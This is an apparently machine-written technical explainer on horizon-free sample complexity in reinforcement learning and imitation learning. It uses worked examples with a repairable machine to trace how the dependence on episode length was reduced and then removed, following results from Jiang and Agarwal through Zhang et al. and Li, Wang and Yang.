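# Horizon-free sample complexity in reinforcement learning and imitation learning

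## What does it mean for learning not to depend on episode length?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In imitation learning, it learns from recordings of an expert's decisions, without rewards. Researchers in both fields usually divide experience into episodes, such as one game, one attempt by a robot to cross a room, or one solution that a language model writes piece by piece. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in an episode, which can range from one to many thousands.

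A learning method is horizon-free if the number of episodes it needs to reach a given accuracy does not grow with the episode length H. Long episodes look harder to learn from than short ones because an early decision may have consequences that appear only much later. Horizon-free methods exist for some problems and provably cannot exist for others. Whether such a method exists depends first of all on how the problem is stated, specifically what counts as a unit of experience and how the loss is scaled.

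### A machine and its operator

The standard model of an episode is the Markov decision process. It consists of S states, A actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action.

For example, suppose a machine is either sound or worn, and each morning its operator chooses to run it or repair it. Running a sound machine earns 1 unit and leaves it worn the next morning with probability 0.1. Running a worn machine earns nothing and leaves it worn. A repair earns nothing and always leaves the machine sound. There are S = 2 states and A = 2 actions. The machine starts sound and the episode lasts H days, so a trajectory is the full list of states and actions over those H days. The environment is time-homogeneous, which means its transition probabilities are the same every day. Chen,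 Chi and colleagues (2026) instead let the probabilities differ from step to step throughout their treatment of finite episodes in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the state and possibly the day. It is stationary if the rule is the same every day. The value of a policy is the average total reward it earns from a given state until the end of the episode. The Bellman equation gives this value recursively, working backwards from the last day. Suppose the operator repairs the machine whenever it is worn. With one day left, a sound machine is worth 1 and a worn one 0. With two days left, a sound machine is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.9, and a worn one is worth 1, because the operator repairs it today and runs it tomorrow. With three days left, a sound machine is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.81. Over 100 days, this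 policy earns about 91 units, whereas never repairing the machine earns about 10.

### Episodes as the unit of experience

A learner who does not know the transition probabilities plays K episodes and may change its policy after each. Its regret is the value it loses against the optimal policy, summed over the K episodes. If it ignores wear for the first 20 episodes of 100 days and plays optimally from then on, its regret is 20 × 81 = 1,620 units. Sample complexity is the number of episodes needed to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of the target. A bound on regret gives one on sample complexity because, as Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) explain in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, the learner can pick one of its K policies at random, and the expected loss of that policy is the regret divided by K. A bound on sample complexity does not give one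 on regret, because a method may play very badly before it finds a good policy.

Both measures count episodes, not decisions, so the total number of decisions a horizon-free method makes still grows in proportion to H. An episode of 1,000 days requires ten times as many decisions as one of 100, but it also provides ten times as many observations. The learner sees a sound machine run on about 909 mornings instead of 91, and each of those mornings is evidence about the same wear rate. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, follow the same convention even when the learner has a simulator and can query any state at will, by counting its queries in batches of H.

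A longer episode provides more data but not necessarily more information. If the machine came from one of two factories, and the two makes wore differently, a longer episode would reveal more about one make but nothing about the other. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes a related point about imitation. Prediction error does not, in general, fall as trajectories lengthen, because the steps of one trajectory depend on each other.

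### Putting rewards on a common scale

The learner that ignored wear for 20 episodes lost 1,620 units at H = 100. With the same history at H = 1,000, it loses about 18,000 units, even though it discovers repairs equally fast, because each episode has more reward at stake. With dense rewards, meaning a reward of up to 1 at every step, a single badly played episode can lose up to H, so no method can keep its regret from growing with H. If the reward per day instead shrinks fast enough as H grows, every method looks horizon-free. Asking whether learning depends on episode length is therefore meaningful only when the reward scale is fixed.

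Total-reward normalisation sets a scale by assuming that the rewards of any one episode are nonnegative and add up to at most 1, or to a fixed R, however long the episode is. If the machine pays 1/H a day, the regret above is 16.2 at H = 100 and 18.0 at H = 1,000. On this scale, Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, asked whether learning must take more samples when episodes are long. Sometimes the task itself sets the scale. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, give the example of a language model that solves mathematics problems for a reward of 0 or 1. The total is at most 1 whether the solution takes a hundred decisions or ten thousand.

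Suppose now that some method has regret √(SAK) when the total reward is at most 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. With dense rewards one can divide every reward by H, run the method and multiply back, which gives H√(SAK). The average loss per episode is then H√(SA/K), and bringing it below ε takes H²SA/ε² episodes. For the machine, with S = A = 2, the figures are:

| Quantity | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
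|---|---|---|---|
| Regret after 10,000 episodes, total reward at most 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Regret after 10,000 episodes, up to 1 per step | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Episodes to come within 0.1, total reward at most 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Episodes to come within 0.1, up to 1 per step | 40,000 | 4,000,000 | 400,000,000 |

The same guarantee is therefore constant, linear or quadratic in H, depending on the reward scale and on whether one counts regret or episodes. The last row grows so fast because a target of 0.1 is only a thousandth of the maximum reward in a 100-day episode, and a method whose average loss falls like 1/√K needs ten thousand times as many episodes to be a hundred times as precise. If the target were a tenth of the maximum, 0.1 × H, the number of episodes would be 400 again. When the loss falls like 1/K, as Foster and colleagues prove for one kind of imitation, dense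 rewards multiply the number of episodes by H rather than H².

The same arithmetic applies to published bounds. Chen and colleagues, who use dense rewards, derive regret of order √(SAH³K) for UCB-VI, a standard algorithm that explores by estimating the value of uncertain actions optimistically. Dividing by H leaves √(SAHK). The remaining √H comes from transition probabilities that may differ at every step, not from the scale of the rewards.

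Normalisation limits the total reward but not how it is spread over the episode. The machine that earns 1/H a day spreads it evenly. Suppose instead that production earns nothing and the operator can also sell the machine. Selling a sound machine gives a reward of 1 and moves it to a third state, sold, where nothing more happens. Every trajectory still totals at most 1, but all of that reward can come from one decision on one day. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, call such rewards spiky.

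A guarantee that holds only for rewards of at most 1/H per step does not cover the sale, where the reward arrives all at once. Dividing all rewards by H makes the guarantee apply, but a loss of ε in the original problem then becomes a loss of ε/H in the scaled one. According to Zhang and colleagues, this multiplies the regret bound by H and the sample complexity bound by H², so a bound that is horizon-free for evenly spread rewards may depend heavily on H when rewards are concentrated in a few steps. They assume only that the total reward is bounded, a weaker condition that they consider more natural for tasks where rewards are rare.

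### Powers, logarithms and nothing at all

Bounds can depend on H to different degrees. When H rises from 100 to 1,000,000, a bound proportional to H grows by a factor of 10,000, while one proportional to log H only triples. A bound is called "nearly horizon-free" if it depends on H only through log H, and "horizon-free" if H does not appear in it.

A factor of three is negligible for most practical purposes, but the distinction matters in principle because H can be exponentially large in the other quantities. If H = 2^S, then log H is proportional to S, and a regret of √(SAK log H) becomes order √(S²AK), as though the environment had many more states. Li, Wang and Yang set out to determine whether the logarithm is necessary.

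The notation Õ, which means "up to logarithmic factors", can hide the difference because papers omit different logarithms. Zhang and colleagues omit all of them, including log H. Zhou and colleagues omit logarithms of S, A, K and the failure probability, but never of H.

Many regret bounds also include a burn-in term, which grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes K. Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound of √(SAK) + S²A, up to logarithmic factors. With S = 100 states and A = 10 actions, the burn-in term S²A is 100,000, and the first term exceeds it only after ten million episodes. A bound whose first term does not contain H may still have H in its burn-in term, in which case it gives no useful guarantee until K is large compared with H.

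### The one-step benchmark

A natural baseline for judging how much harder long episodes make learning is an episode with one decision. Reinforcement learning with H = 1 is the contextual bandit problem: the learner sees one of S contexts, chooses one of A actions, collects a reward, and starts again, so it has no future to plan for. In the machine example, repairs are pointless when H = 1 because there is no second day on which they could help.

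The best achievable regret for this problem is of order √(SAK), up to logarithms. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, derives the upper bound by running a separate copy of a standard method for each context. Each copy has regret of about √(An) after n rounds. The total is largest when all contexts come up equally often, K/S times each, which gives S × √(AK/S) = √(SAK). With 100 contexts, 10 actions and 100,000 rounds, each copy runs for 1,000 rounds and has a regret of about 100, so the total is about 10,000, or an average of 0.1 per round. A matching lower bound shows that no general method can do better by more than a constant factor.

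The sample complexity benchmark is SA/ε² episodes. Reinforcement learning includes the contextual bandit as a special case, so it cannot be easier in general. If a method attains √(SAK) regret for every H, long episodes and unknown transitions have not made learning harder.

### Learning from an expert

An imitation learner receives n demonstrations, which are trajectories of an expert's states and actions, without rewards. It aims for a small imitation gap, which is the expert's expected total reward minus its own. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert is optimal, and the learner only has to do as well as the expert. Like Sriraman and colleagues, they call this gap "regret", although it is measured for one final policy and not summed over episodes of learning.

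The learner chooses from a policy class, Π, such as all the policies that one neural network can represent with different parameters. Realizability is the assumption that Π contains the expert's policy. If it doesn't, the class is misspecified. This happens, for instance, if the operator judges wear by the machine's noise but the recordings contain no sound.

The size of a policy class is measured by log|Π|, the logarithm of the number of policies in it, and it is easy to miss that this can grow with H. The machine has two states with two possible actions in each, so it has four deterministic stationary policies, and log|Π| is about 1.4 for any H. If the policy can use an unrelated rule each day, the class has 4^H members, and log|Π| is about 139 at H = 100. Parameter sharing, which means using one set of parameters for all steps, avoids this growth. The rule can still change from day to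 day, because the day can be an input. The networks behind language models share parameters this way.

Behavior cloning, the simplest method, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's recorded actions. The learner never sees what happens after a mistake that the expert did not make. In the recordings, the expert repairs a worn machine and it is sound again the next day, but a learner that fails to repair it may face a worn machine for a week. Compounding error is the growth of the imitation gap with H that results when early mistakes lead to such unfamiliar states. In interactive imitation, the learner acts and asks the expert what it would do in the states reached. This demands more of the expert, who has to stay available. Many authors call learning from recordings alone "offline" and the interactive kind "online".

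Recoverability, μ, is the most total reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. Under dense rewards, the machine has μ = 1, because a missed or needless repair loses at most one day's output, however long the episode. If there were also an action that scrapped the machine permanently, taking it by mistake on the first of 100 days would lose about 91 units, and μ would grow with H.

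### Comparing a copy with the original

The theory of imitation needs a loss for training and a distance for judging the result. Log loss is the negative log-probability that the learner gives to the expert's actions, summed over a trajectory. If the machine is worn and the expert repairs it, a learner that gave repair a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 for that action. At 0.99 the loss is 0.010, and at zero it is infinite. Counting wrong predictions would score the first two learners the same, because repair is the most likely action for both.

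Hellinger distance compares two probability distributions. Its square is the sum, over all outcomes, of (√p − √q)², where p and q are the two probabilities of the outcome. For an expert who always repairs a worn machine and a copy that does so with probability 0.9, the squared distance is (1 − √0.9)² + (0 − √0.1)², or about 0.103. If the expert instead repairs it half the time and the copy 60% of the time, the probabilities again differ by 0.1, but the squared distance is only about 0.010. Small departures from certainty can be detected with few observations, whereas telling a 50% repair rate from a 60% one takes roughly ten times as many.

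Some papers define the squared distance with a factor of 1/2 in front. The values here follow Foster and colleagues, who omit it, so the maximum is 2. Sriraman and colleagues include it, which makes the maximum 1 and turns 0.103 into 0.051. The choice changes the constants in theorems but not the dependence on H.

In imitation learning, we compare whole trajectories. Over 100 days the expert meets about nine worn mornings. If there are exactly nine, a copy that repairs with probability 0.9 each time, and otherwise matches the expert, makes all nine repairs with probability 0.39. The squared distance between the two trajectory distributions is then about 0.76. Over 1,000 days, with about 91 worn mornings, it is 1.98, almost the maximum. The same error rate per decision makes a far worse copy of a long episode than of a short one, so the error per decision must fall as H grows to keep the trajectory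 distance fixed.

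## Why did long episodes look costly in reinforcement learning, and what removes most of that cost?

A learner that estimates transition probabilities from data always gets them slightly wrong. It then plans with those probabilities for H steps, so it seems bound to repeat the same error H times.

### How a small error adds up

Suppose a machine breaks down beyond repair with probability 0.001 a day, and its operator earns a single reward of 1 if it is still running after 1,000 days. The only action is to run it, so the learner only has to estimate the value, which is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368. If the learner estimates the daily breakdown probability as 0.0011, it gets a value of 0.333, so an error of 0.0001 in the daily probability causes an error of 0.035 in the value. In a 100-day episode, the same daily error would change the value by only 0.009.

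The general form of this argument is the simulation lemma. Let η be the largest difference between the probabilities that the learner's model and the real environment assign to any event on the next step. Suppose the same policy runs in both, starting from the same state. The two runs can be paired so that, if they have agreed so far, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − η. They then agree for all H steps with probability at least (1 − η)^H, which is at least 1 − Hη. Runs that agree earn the same reward, and if the total reward lies between 0 and 1, runs that diverge differ in reward by at most 1. The value error is therefore at most min(Hη, 1). *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives this bound and contrasts it with the error bound for predicting an action's value directly, which has no factor of H.

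With dense rewards, runs that diverge early can differ by up to H in total reward, and the bound becomes quadratic in H. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the quadratic form for discounted rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t and 1/(1 − γ) replaces the horizon.

The bound Hη is slightly pessimistic because it keeps counting errors after the two runs have diverged. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives a version that grows sublinearly with the transition error and shows that it is tight, including the constants. A more careful analysis therefore cannot remove the dependence on the horizon if we know only the size of the errors.

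The number of episodes needed depends on how fast η shrinks. A frequency based on N observations is typically off by up to about 1/√N, ignoring constants. If each of n episodes visits the same state-action pair H times, then N = nH and η is about 1/√(nH). Multiplying by H gives a value error of √(H/n), so an accuracy of ε takes H/ε² episodes. Longer episodes supply more data, but H times the data reduces η by a factor of only √H, while the number of steps over which the error adds up grows by a factor of H.

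### What Jiang and Agarwal asked

Jiang and Agarwal observed in *Open Problem* that the number of episodes hardly depended on the horizon in the best recent bounds, although people regarded long horizons as very challenging. They suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty, and asked whether one could prove a lower bound that grows with the horizon without those assumptions.

*Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes two such assumptions. One was that no single reward exceeds 1/H, which rules out spiky rewards. The other was that the target accuracy was finer than 1/H.

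A bound can leave out H if it covers only very small ε. Suppose a method needs SA/ε² + S²AH/ε episodes to reach accuracy ε. The first term, which doesn't depend on H, is larger only when ε is below 1/(SH). With two states, two actions and H = 1,000, that means ε below 0.0005. At ε = 0.1, the first term is 400 and the second is 80,000. Jiang and Agarwal argued that in long tasks such as motor control, the coarser accuracy targets are the interesting ones.

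They conjectured that some environments require on the order of SAH/ε² episodes even when the total reward is at most 1, which is the same linear growth in H that the simulation argument gives. This was consistent with the evidence available in 2018, when every known method needed a number of episodes at least proportional to H. Wang and colleagues knew of none that did better, even with a simulator to query at will.

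The known lower bounds, however, contained no H on this reward scale. *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2015), for instance, builds a hard environment out of many small bandit problems, and a good policy has to solve a large share of them. The difficulty comes from how much there is to learn, which does not grow with the length of the episode. Either the lower bounds were too weak or the methods used more samples than necessary. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the lower bounds were too weak.

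### The variances share a fixed total

The estimate √(H/n) is based on the worst case at every step, in which the transition is as unpredictable as a coin flip and the entire reward depends on the outcome. An episode whose total reward is at most 1 cannot contain many such steps.

To see why, fix a policy and keep a running forecast of the episode's total reward, namely the reward collected so far plus the value of the current state. The forecast starts at the value of the first state and ends at the actual total. By the Bellman equation, each forecast is the average of the next one over the possible next states. The revisions therefore average zero whatever happened before, which makes revisions at different steps uncorrelated, and the variances of uncorrelated quantities add up. If the starting state is fixed and each reward depends only on the state and action, this gives

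Var(r₁ + … + r_H) = Σ E[Var(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) | s_h, a_h)],

where r_h is the reward at step h, V_{h+1} is the value from the next step on, and the sum runs over all H steps. This is the law of total variance. A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the sum on the right is at most 1/4 for any H. The average variance per step is at most 1/(4H).

For the machine that may break down, the total reward is 1 with probability 0.368 and otherwise 0, so its variance is 0.368 × 0.632, or 0.233. On the last days, the expected reward is almost 1 if the machine is running and 0 if it has broken down, so each day's variance is about 0.001 while the machine runs. On the first day the variance is only about 0.00014, because the expected reward of a running machine is then just 0.368. After a breakdown, the daily variance is zero. Averaged over episodes, the 1,000 daily variances also add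 up to 0.233.

The variance determines how accurately the learner can estimate a value. An error in the transition probabilities matters only if it changes the average value of the next state. Bernstein's inequality bounds that change by about √(v/N), plus a smaller term of order 1/N, where N is the number of observations and v is the variance of the next state's value. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler but uses only the range of the values, so its bound is about √(1/N) even when the variance is tiny.

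Return to the state-action pair that the learner visits H times in each of n episodes. It has nH observations. Suppose the variance is 1/H at every step, which is the right order of magnitude when the total is bounded. The error at one step is √((1/H)/(nH)) = 1/(H√n), and over H steps it adds up to

H · √((1/H)/(nH)) = 1/√n.

The horizon therefore cancels out of the sum. If the variance were 1 at every step, the sum would be H · √(1/(nH)) = √(H/n), as in the simulation argument. With H = 1,000 and n = 100, the error bound is 0.1 when the horizon cancels and 3.2 when it doesn't. A bound of 3.2 is useless because the total reward is at most 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 100,000 episodes instead of 100.

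The same happens in the breakdown example. In 100 episodes the learner sees about 63,200 running days and 63 breakdowns. Its estimate of the breakdown probability is typically off by about 0.00013, which changes the estimated value by about 0.046. If it had allowed for the uncertainty of a coin flip, it would have had to assume a daily error of 0.002, which adds up to 2 over the whole episode.

The argument also works when the variances differ between steps, because for a given total variance, the sum of their square roots is largest when they are equal. If all the variance falls on one step, as it might when the operator sells the machine, the total error is √(1/(nH)). The argument does require the transitions to be the same at every step, since otherwise the learner could not pool its nH observations.

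The same idea extends to regret over K episodes. The regret is roughly the sum of √(v/N) over all steps of all episodes, where N is now the number of earlier visits to the current pair. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the square root of the sum of the variances times the square root of the sum of the 1/N terms. The variances add up to at most about K. The 1/N terms for one pair are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which add up to about log(KH), and there are SA pairs. The regret is then of order √(SAK log(KH)). Zhou and colleagues split the regret in this way, with a third factor because the estimates must be accurate at every step at once. Their own algorithm also removes the log H.

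This calculation used the true value function, which a learner does not have. Most algorithms, like UCB-VI, explore through optimism, which means they add a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions to keep it above the true value. They have to compute the variance in that bonus from their own value estimates, which also contain errors. After 2018, the difficulty was in handling those errors.

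### A leading term without H

Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, gave the first partial answer with an algorithm called EULER. Its regret has a leading term of √((G²/H) · SAT), where G is the largest total reward possible in an episode and T = KH is the total number of decisions. When G = 1, this term becomes √(SAK). EULER does not need G as an input, because its bonus depends on the variance of the estimated values and shrinks when that variance is small. In an environment with no randomness, the variance is zero and the regret grows only logarithmically with K.

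A bonus computed from estimated values may be too small, and the algorithm then stops being optimistic. EULER therefore keeps upper and lower estimates of each state's value and adds a correction based on the gap between them. The gap closes as data accumulate, so the correction shrinks faster than the main part of the bonus and does not affect the leading term.

The bound still has a burn-in term of order S²AH² + S^(3/2)AH^(5/2). With two states, two actions and H = 100, this term is about 650,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret can never exceed K when the total reward in each episode is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative for roughly the first 650,000 episodes. At H = 10,000 the figure is 57 billion. Zanette and Brunskill said that they had answered part of the question, and left open whether the horizon could also be removed from the burn-in term, which is the term that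 matters for the coarse targets Jiang and Agarwal cared about.

### Comparing whole policies

Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020 by listing candidate policies and estimating the total reward of each one directly. Nearly all earlier methods worked backwards through the Bellman equation and had to control how errors pass from one step to the next.

The list has to contain a good policy for any environment the learner might face. Rounding all transition probabilities and rewards to a fine grid leaves finitely many possible environments, and the list contains an optimal policy for each. The true environment is close to one of the rounded ones, and the optimal policy for that one is nearly optimal in the true environment. As in the simulation argument, rounding errors add up over the episode, so the grid spacing must shrink in proportion to 1/H. A finer grid makes the list longer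 but requires only moderately more data. The list has at most about (HS/ε)^(S²A) policies, up to constants in the base and exponent, and the number of episodes needed to compare M policies depends on log M, because the chance that one policy's estimate is far off falls exponentially with the number of trajectories.

For an environment with two states and two actions and an accuracy of 0.1, their construction allows up to about 5 × 10⁵⁷ policies at H = 100. The natural logarithm of that bound is 133, and it rises to 160 at H = 1,000. For the set of all deterministic policies, which can use an unrelated rule each day, the logarithm rises from 139 to 1,386 over the same range.

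Running each policy separately would still take far too many episodes, so the second part of the method reuses data. The learner keeps an ordered list of the outcomes it has observed for each state-action pair. To simulate a policy, it starts from the first state, looks up the policy's action, takes the first unused outcome for that pair, moves to the state recorded there, and repeats. If no list runs out, the simulated trajectory has the same distribution as a real trajectory of that policy.

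If a list runs out, the simulation fails. The learner runs many independent simulations to see how often this happens. If failures are rare, it accepts the simulated trajectories. Otherwise, it runs the policy in the real environment and adds the outcomes to its store. Frequent failure means that the policy visits some pair much more often than all earlier policies did. This cannot continue for long, because no policy can visit a pair more than H times in an episode. The proof shows that the number of real episodes depends on H only through logarithms.

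The resulting bound is of order S⁵A⁴/ε³, with logarithmic factors that include log H. This settled the 2018 question by ruling out a lower bound that grows polynomially with H. The algorithm is not usable in practice because the learner must simulate every policy on the list, so its running time is exponential in S and A. For very small ε, it also needs more episodes than the older methods. Wang and colleagues conjectured that SA/ε² episodes suffice, up to logarithmic factors, and asked whether an ordinary optimistic algorithm could achieve a logarithmic dependence on H.

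### A bonus that needs no correction

Zhang and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can attain regret of √(SAK) + S²A, up to logarithms. Their algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation, differs from its predecessors mainly in its simpler bonus.

The algorithm counts visits to each state-action pair and records where they led. It updates its estimates for a pair only when the number of visits reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so it rarely has to plan again. To plan, it works backwards from the last step and computes, for each state and action,

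Q_h = min{ r̂ + P̂V_{h+1} + b_h, 1 }.

Here r̂ is the estimated reward, P̂V_{h+1} is the average of the next step's estimated values under the observed frequencies, and b_h is the bonus. The cap is there because no episode pays more than 1. The state's value V_h is the largest Q_h among its actions, and the learner always takes the action with the largest Q_h. The bonus is

b_h = c₁√(Var(P̂, V_{h+1}) · ι/n) + c₂√(r̂ · ι/n) + c₃ · ι/n,

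where n is the number of visits at the last update and ι = ln(2/δ) grows slowly as the permitted failure probability δ falls. The first term is Bernstein's allowance for chance in the transitions, with the variance computed from the learner's own estimates. The second does the same for the rewards. It can use r̂ in place of a variance because a quantity between 0 and 1 never has a variance larger than its mean. The third term covers pairs with few visits, where the observed variance may be zero only because the learner has not yet seen anything unusual.

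Earlier algorithms with the same leading term added a correction to the bonus because the V_{h+1} in it is an estimate. In the analysis, that correction required the estimate to be within ε/H of the true optimal value at every step, so that the errors would sum to at most ε. This requirement alone makes the number of episodes grow at least linearly with H.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the correction by ensuring that the right-hand side of the planning formula never falls when V_{h+1} rises. Suppose V_{h+1} is at least the true optimal value at step h + 1. Replacing it with the true optimal value then cannot raise Q_h. With the true value in the formula, Bernstein's inequality guarantees that the bonus covers the estimation error, so the result is at least the true optimal Q_h. The original Q_h is therefore optimistic too, and the same argument applies at each step from the last back to the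 first, without requiring a bound on how close the estimate is to the true value.

This property is not automatic, because raising the estimated value of a bad outcome reduces the variance and therefore the bonus. Suppose a learner has seen one breakdown in 1,024 days, with ι = 5.3, and a running machine is worth 1. If the estimated value of a broken machine rises from 0 to 0.1, the average value of the next state rises by about 0.0001, but a bonus with only the variance term and a constant of 1 falls by about 0.0002. The learner therefore rates running the machine lower, even though it now rates a broken machine higher.

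The third term prevents this. In the proof, Zhang and colleagues reduce the transition part of the bonus to the larger of (20/3)√(Var · ι/n) and (400/9)ι/n. When the variance is small, the second expression is larger, and it does not change with V. When the variance is large enough that the first expression is larger, that expression decreases at most (20/3)² ÷ (400/9) times as fast as the average rises, and the two constants are chosen to make this ratio exactly 1.

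The constants are chosen to make the proof work and are a poor guide to practice. In the bonus, c₁ is about 51 and c₃ is about 60. After 65,536 running days, or roughly 104 episodes, the bonus for a day near the end of the breakdown example is still about 0.02. A bonus of that size on each of 1,000 days would add up to almost 20 times the entire reward.

The law of total variance applies to the value function of an actual policy, but V_h is an optimistic estimate that may not belong to any policy, so Zhang and colleagues bound its total variance indirectly. They show that it is at most a constant multiple of the number of episodes plus the accumulated bonuses, plus the square root of the total variance of V². The same inequality bounds the total variance of V² using that of V⁴, and so on. The last term in this chain needs only a crude bound proportional to KH, because each step back takes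 a square root, which reduces a million to 1,000, then to about 32, then to about 5.6. About log₂(KH) steps suffice, so the horizon enters the bound only through logarithms.

The table compares the results for two states, two actions and an accuracy of 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms. The EULER figures are for an average regret below 0.1 per episode.

| Bound | Number of episodes | H = 100 | H = 10,000 |
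|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum conjectured in 2018 | SAH/ε² | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Zanette and Brunskill | SA/ε² + (S²AH² + S^(3/2)AH^(5/2))/ε | 6.5 million | 570 billion |
| Wang and colleagues | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | 512,000 | 512,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | 480 | 480 |
| One-step benchmark | SA/ε² | 400 | 400 |

The last two rows differ by the burn-in term, S²A/ε. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a learner that has to explore can avoid it. When the learner can query a simulator about any state, the optimal bound has no such term.

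## Can the remaining logarithmic dependence be removed?

The regret bound of Monotonic Value Propagation still grows with log H, which matters when episodes are exponentially long. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) considers the case H = 2^K, where K is the number of episodes. Log H is then about 0.69K, so √(SAK log H) grows in proportion to K. With two states and two actions it is about 1.7K, so the bound guarantees nothing, because regret can never exceed K.

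### Where the logarithm comes from

One source of the remaining logarithmic dependence is the chain of about log₂(KH) inequalities for the variances of V², V⁴ and so on. Zhang and colleagues found this source fairly easy to remove. If a quantity lies between 0 and 1, the variance of its square is at most four times its own variance. The total variance of V² is therefore at most four times that of V, so the chain can stop after one step.

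The visit counts are harder to handle. The regret analysis adds up 1/N over all visits to a state-action pair, where N is the number of visits before the current episode. A pair that the learner visits H times in every episode causes no trouble. By the eleventh episode it has 10H observations, so H more visits add only H × 1/(10H) = 0.1. The problem is a count that doubles in every episode, because N new visits then add N × 1/N = 1 each time. An episode allows at most H visits, so the doubling can continue for about 10 episodes at H = 1,000, about 20 at H = 1,000,000, and all K episodes at H = 2^K.

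A third source of logarithmic dependence remains even if the learner has plenty of data. Its estimated transition probabilities must give nearly the right average for the next step's optimal value, and that value function differs at every step because the number of steps left changes, even though the environment does not. A concentration inequality such as Bernstein's fails with probability δ for one value function, so by a union bound, the chance of any failure across H of them is at most Hδ. To keep the total at most δ, each one is allowed a failure probability of only δ/H, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(H/δ) in the bound.

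The learner could instead estimate the whole transition distribution accurately enough for all possible value functions at once, but this replaces log(1/δ) with S + log(1/δ). According to Zhou and colleagues, a straightforward analysis therefore gives an extra factor of min{log H, S}, even if the learner knew all H optimal value functions in advance.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Li, Wang and Yang were the first to remove the dependence on H completely. Their algorithm needs (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ episodes, where O(S) stands for a constant multiple of S. The result refuted a conjecture by Wang and colleagues that some power of log H was unavoidable.

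Their analysis is easiest to follow when the learner has a simulator and can draw about H samples of every state-action pair. Suppose that one pair leads to either of two states with probability 1/2, that H = 10,000, and that the learner estimates the probabilities as 0.51 and 0.49. Consider a trajectory that visits the pair 10,000 times and goes each way 5,000 times. The 5,000 transitions to the first state are 1.02^5000, or about 10⁴³, times as probable in the learner's model as in reality. The other 5,000 are less probable by a factor of about 7 × 10⁴³. Almost all of this cancels, because the two estimates must add up to 1:

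(1.02 × 0.98)^5000 = 0.9996^5000 ≈ 0.135.

For an estimation error of 1/√H, this ratio stays near 0.135 however large H is. When H is 10,000, that error is 0.01, and if more batches of samples reduce it to 0.001, the ratio rises to 0.98. The cancellation works only for trajectories in which the two outcomes occur about as often as expected, but by Chebyshev's inequality these make up nearly all of the probability. The analysis also discards trajectories that contain a transition with a probability far below 1/H, since few episodes contain one. If the model assigns nearly the right probability to almost every trajectory, it gives nearly the right value for every policy, and errors don't accumulate over the H steps. With a simulator, Li, Wang and Yang's method needs S⁶A⁴/ε³ batches of H queries.

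### Exploring with stationary policies

Without a simulator, the learner has to find policies that reach each state-action pair often enough. It cannot try every time-dependent policy because the number of such policies is exponential in H. The number of deterministic stationary policies is A^S, which does not depend on H, but it is not obvious that these policies suffice.

As final policies they may not. Suppose a machine never wears out, earns 1/H a day, and can be sold once for 1. The best plan is to run it until the last day and then sell it, which earns 2 − 1/H. A deterministic stationary policy either sells on the first day or never sells, and earns 1 in both cases. (Halving all the rewards would keep the total below 1.)

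For collecting data, however, it is enough if some stationary policy visits a pair a fixed fraction as often as the best time-dependent policy, because the learner can make up the difference by repeating it. Li, Wang and Yang prove this by way of discounted problems, which never end. The future of a discounted problem looks the same on every day, so some stationary policy is optimal. They choose the discount factor

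γ = 1 − ln(8S^(4S))/H,

which makes the weight at step H roughly 1/(8S^(4S)). They then show that a stationary policy's discounted value is at most twice its value over H steps, and at least 1/(64S^(8S)) of it. Combining the two inequalities, some stationary policy earns at least 1/(128S^(8S)) of the best possible H-step total. If the reward is 1 for each visit to a given pair, the same statement applies to visits.

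The upper inequality requires showing that a policy cannot visit a state rarely in the first H steps and then very often afterwards. Any path with more than S states passes through some state twice. Cutting out the loop leaves a shorter path that is at least as probable, so the policy can also reach early any state it can reach late. Counting the paths produces the factor S^(4S). The final guarantee is only one part in 8.4 million with two states and one part in 10⁸² with ten, but these fractions do not shrink as H grows.

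A policy can also visit a pair many times on average but rarely reach it. If a policy visits a pair H times with probability 1/√H, and otherwise never, it averages √H visits, but the learner may have to run it √H times before seeing the pair at all. The algorithm therefore combines two stationary policies in each episode. The first is meant to reach the pair, and the second takes over there and is meant to return to it as often as possible. Under the second policy, the waiting times between returns are independent and have the same distribution, so the number of visits is unlikely to fall far below its average. The learner tries every combination of two stationary policies for every pair, which takes 64 episodes per round when S = A = 2 and about 5 × 10¹⁵ when S = 10 and A = 5.

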